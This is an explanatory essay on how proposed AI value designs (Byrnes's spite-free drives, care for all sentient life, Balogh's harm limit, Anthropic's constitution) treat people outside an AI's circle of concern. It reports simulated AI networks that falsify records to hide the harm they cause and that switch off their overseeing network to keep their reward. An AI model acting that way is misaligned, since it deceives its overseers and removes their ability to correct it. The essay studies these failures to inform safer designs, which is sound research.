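In July 2026 Byrnes described how he would adapt human social drives for an AI. He would keep the two rewards that make us want our friends to be happy and to approve of us, and omit the two that make us enjoy our enemies' suffering and want to provoke them. In his model, designers could do this by permanently setting the AI to see everyone as a friend.

In the earlier example, Ana gave her boss a weight of 2, her neighbour 0.5 and the man who burgled her house −2. With the setting fixed at "friend", the burglar's weight becomes +2, and she minds his fall as much as her boss's. She also can no longer feel better about someone's suffering by hating them. But a stranger who seems unimportant might still have a weight of only 0.05, and anyone she doesn't register as a person has a weight of zero.

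An AI that gives strangers a low weight can harm many of them without malice. Suppose its ward has a weight of 2 and a stranger has 0.05, a ratio of 40:1. If stopping the stranger would hurt him as much as he might hurt the ward, the AI acts whenever it puts the chance that he is hostile above 2.5%. In the earlier example, strangers who showed the warning sign had about an 8% chance of being hostile, so this AI would attack all 108 of them, including the 99 who were harmless.

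Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still use ordinary planning to fight bullies out of sympathy for their victims, so he isn't worried that it would be too gentle with them. That is plausible, but the same sympathy and planning would also lead it to fight someone it had mistaken for a bully.

Byrnes is less sure that designers can remove spite cleanly. In his model, we sense what other people feel by briefly simulating it, and an AI that lacked a major human emotion might simulate people badly. Such an AI might need a very small amount of spite, or need it only during training. He also considers replacing the simulation with something that doesn't imitate biology.

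He wants to keep the approval reward because sympathy alone could be disastrous. An AI that cared only about how people felt might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Wanting approval can lead to pride in being honest and in respecting what other people want. But it may also lead an AI to please the people whose opinions it cares about, and it may care very little about outsiders' opinions.

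Byrnes wavered on whether such virtues would survive in an AI too powerful for anyone to catch or shame. As a reason for hope, he noted that people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom will expose them. He concluded that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

All this concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that learns somewhat as the brain does and whose programmers write its reward function. Today's language models can write hostile sentences about an out-group because they learned from people who wrote such sentences, so the hostility doesn't come from a separate drive that designers could leave out.

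### Widening the circle of wards

An outsider is usually safer if the AI starts to count him as a ward. But Byrnes prefers an AI that cares specifically about people, which leaves animals dependent on human goodwill. If the AI's detector responded too widely, it might spend resources on things that feel nothing, such as a photograph of a person, instead of helping a real person.

The human detector is a poor guide because it changes with experience. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that his friends care. Byrnes speculates that people in ancient Mesopotamia, who fed and dressed their idols, saw realistic images as alive.

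Engineers could test how accurately a detector recognizes human faces and speech, but they have no comparable test for sentience. However, if an AI is built to care only about humans, its concern may be hard to widen later. Byrnes warns that anything designers leave out of a supremely powerful AI's values may be missing from the future for good, unless the AI defers to people. He was thinking of things like laughter and love, but the warning applies to animals too.

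On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that companies should aspire to build an AI that cares about a much wider group, all sentient life. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He thinks an AI that cares about all sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He suggests that people have some empathy for animals because we understand others with the same brain circuit we use to understand ourselves.

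Even if AIs do become sentient, this argument doesn't show that they would care about others. Using one circuit for itself and others would help an AI understand what others feel, but a con artist can understand his victims' feelings and still harm them. If care did spread from the AI's model of itself, it might be strongest toward the beings most like the AI, which would be other AIs.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. He expects trillions of them, and later quadrillions, so humans would be a tiny minority of the wards. Giving humans priority might not help much. Suppose there are 8 billion people and 8 trillion AIs, and the system gives each person 100 times the weight of each AI. A proposed policy would take 5 units of welfare from every person and give 1 unit to every AI. The loss to people is 40 billion units. The gain to AIs is 8 trillion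 units, which counts as 80 billion after dividing by 100, so the system adopts the policy.

Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, but he thought companies should have it on a short list of ideas. He also said that capping the power of the strongest AI would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. Without a cap, he thought, we might not like what a very powerful system did if it single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal like caring for sentient life.

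### Making harm a limit

Under the remedies so far, a large enough benefit to one person can still outweigh a serious harm to another. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, removes this trade-off. Csaba Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Budapest, argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his experiments, a "mother" network therefore teaches a "child" network which actions are acceptable and then leaves. When the child acts, it follows these steps:

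1. It gives each possible action a score from 0 to 1 for every recipient, meaning everyone whose welfare the system represents.
2. It keeps only the lowest of these scores for each action.
3. If any action scores at least one half, it rules out all those that score less. If none does, it allows only the action or actions with the highest score.
4. It chooses whichever of the remaining actions it likes best.

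Suppose an AI looks after Mina, who needs a medicine tonight. Omar, a patient down the corridor, has a dose that he needs just as badly. The AI could take his dose, send for another that will arrive a little late, or do nothing. With invented scores, and Mina's weight ten times Omar's, the two methods compare like this:

| Action | Mina's score | Omar's score | Weighted sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
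| Take Omar's dose | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Send for another dose | 0.7 | 1 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |

An AI that maximises the weighted sum robs Omar. Under Balogh's rule, the AI has to send for another dose instead, even if it gives Mina a thousand times Omar's weight. The rule also forbids doing nothing, so it protects Mina from neglect as well as Omar from theft.

If the pharmacy has no other dose, neither remaining action reaches one half. The AI must then do nothing, because that scores 0.2 and the other action scores 0. This agrees with the common view that injuring someone is worse than failing to help, but the result depends on how bad designers judge each harm to be. If they gave Omar's loss a score of 0.2 as well, the two actions would tie, and the AI could choose between them based on its preference for Mina.

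Balogh shows why an ordinary penalty is weaker. In his simulation, the child gets 3 points of thanks for helping someone. If harming that person carries a penalty of c, the child prefers harm whenever its own task is worth more than 3 + c. A penalty of 1,000 therefore fails if the task is worth 1,004. A penalty works reliably only if designers know how large the AI's values can get. If those values always lie between −M and M, the penalty must be greater than 2M.

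### Testing the limit

Balogh tested the rule in two tiny simulated worlds. In one, people ask for water, which is sometimes poisoned, and the child has two steps to serve them or carry on with its own task. In the other, it has to answer people without saying a harmful word. He then trained the networks on another task that tended to make them worse at telling harmless speech from harmful speech. The networks kept a change only if they could still make all the judgements they had learned.

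Across 486 episodes, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm. They completed all 270 speech tasks without a harmful word. In 54 of the water episodes, someone's request went unmet, but no choice could have prevented this. In a matched comparison from 162 starting points, a network with no limit caused avoidable harm 144 times. However, the limit cut the reward a network earned from its own task to about a third.

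The scores have to account for later effects. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, a child that spends one step on its own task does no immediate harm, but then has too little time to replace the water and serve it. A version of the limit based only on immediate effects caused 18 avoidable harms in the same comparison. An earlier preregistered test failed as a whole, partly because its pass mark was set below the amount of harm that was unavoidable. In that test, one run in five also caused a lot of avoidable harm because the network had learned to score only immediate effects.

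Nobody in these worlds threatens anyone, so the experiments don't show how an AI following the rule would treat a suspected attacker. Balogh's scores assume the worst possible outcome of each action. If a stranger could conceivably attack the ward, leaving him alone scores badly for the ward, while attacking him scores badly for the stranger. It might be that no action would reach one half, and the AI would fall back on the action with the least bad score. The rule also doesn't take into account whether the stranger is to blame.

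### People the system does not represent

The limit protects only those who have a score. Balogh showed this by adding a second thirsty person whom the network's description of the world left out. With two steps left, the network gave a score of 1 to spending one on its own work, because it could still serve the person in its description. The correct score was 0.2, because the one remaining step was not enough to serve both people. In a world of four people, the old scores permitted 96 unsafe choices of this general kind.

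An AI might also hide harm to people from its own safeguards. In another experiment, Balogh gave the child an action that earned a high reward and falsified the record of what happened to the person waiting. A child that learned from these records took this action on almost every step, and someone was waiting about half the time. It caused 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, while the records showed no harm. A child that judged what had actually happened to the person did no avoidable harm, but it needed information that the first child lacked.

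Biased training can weaken the limit too. Suppose ignoring a request should score 0.2, but part of the training signal is always 1, meaning everything is fine. If that part makes up 37.5% of the signal, the learned score approaches 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5, and the limit no longer rules out ignoring people. Feedback from users who are pleased with an answer that hurts someone else could have a similar effect.

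The mother network was an outsider too, because the child's scores covered only the people asking for water. When Balogh let the child switch her off, the child had a reason to do so unless helping people was worth at least 82% as much as its own task. With helping worth 3 and the task worth 6, children that lost their reward whenever she stopped them often switched her off. The engineers who wanted to replace the hospital AI would be in the same position unless its designers had included them among the people it cared about, or had protected the off switch separately.

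A language model under the rule would have to work out from ordinary text who is affected and how. In these simulations, Balogh supplied that information and the definition of harm.

### Written principles

Companies can also write down how a model should treat outsiders, then train it on that description. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions it acts on, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users. A non-principal might be the other side in a negotiation, or someone whose words Claude is translating for a user.

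Under the January 2026 text, Claude should keep caring about the wellbeing of people in a conversation who aren't its principals. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. Principals get priority by design, but outsiders can expect at least honesty. If Claude is negotiating rent for a tenant, for example, it shouldn't lie to the landlord, but it needn't tell him that the tenant would pay more.

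Claude's courtesy toward other AI agents is more conditional. Claude may treat them with suspicion if they are clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. Unfamiliarity alone is not enough, but Claude still has to judge when an agent meets that standard.

The passage on negotiation contains less about people who are absent from the conversation, such as the residents of a homeless shelter that a user wants to keep off his street. Other parts of the text give them some protection by limiting obedience when an instruction would seriously harm others. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. This is the same kind of limit as Balogh's, but writing a persuasive letter against a shelter would be far from violating it.

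Most of the document leaves more to judgement. Yuval Shany's article, excerpted in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describes it as mainly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. Standards can cover cases that nobody foresaw, such as an unusual conflict between a user and a neighbour, but it is harder to tell whether the model has broken them.

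Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude, but admits on the document's web page that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Some specialised models don't fully fit it either. Business training contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that training for other purposes can work against a stated principle.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of the passage about non-principals. In Chen's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no bias when it knew only the group labels, but so did GPT-6 Astra, which comes from a different company. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the passage, then compare how the models treat Maya's rival Tom.

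### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Selectivity | Priority | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit hostile drives | Remains | Remains | Removes the built-in source |
| Widen the circle | Falls, if the AI recognises the new wards | Remains unless all wards count equally | Falls toward the new wards |
| Make harm a limit | Remains for anyone without a score | Can't justify serious harm if an acceptable action exists | Can't lead to serious harm under the same condition |
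| Write principles | Asks for concern for non-principals | Keeps it, within limits | Discourages it, with an unmeasured effect |

A designer could use Byrnes's friendly setting to prevent spite and Balogh's limit to stop favouritism from doing serious harm. Neither would help a person the AI had failed to notice. To test for this, researchers could mention someone only in passing, perhaps as a name on a delivery list, and make one of the AI's options harmful to that person. If the AI chose the same option with the name deleted, they would have reason to suspect that it had never considered that person.
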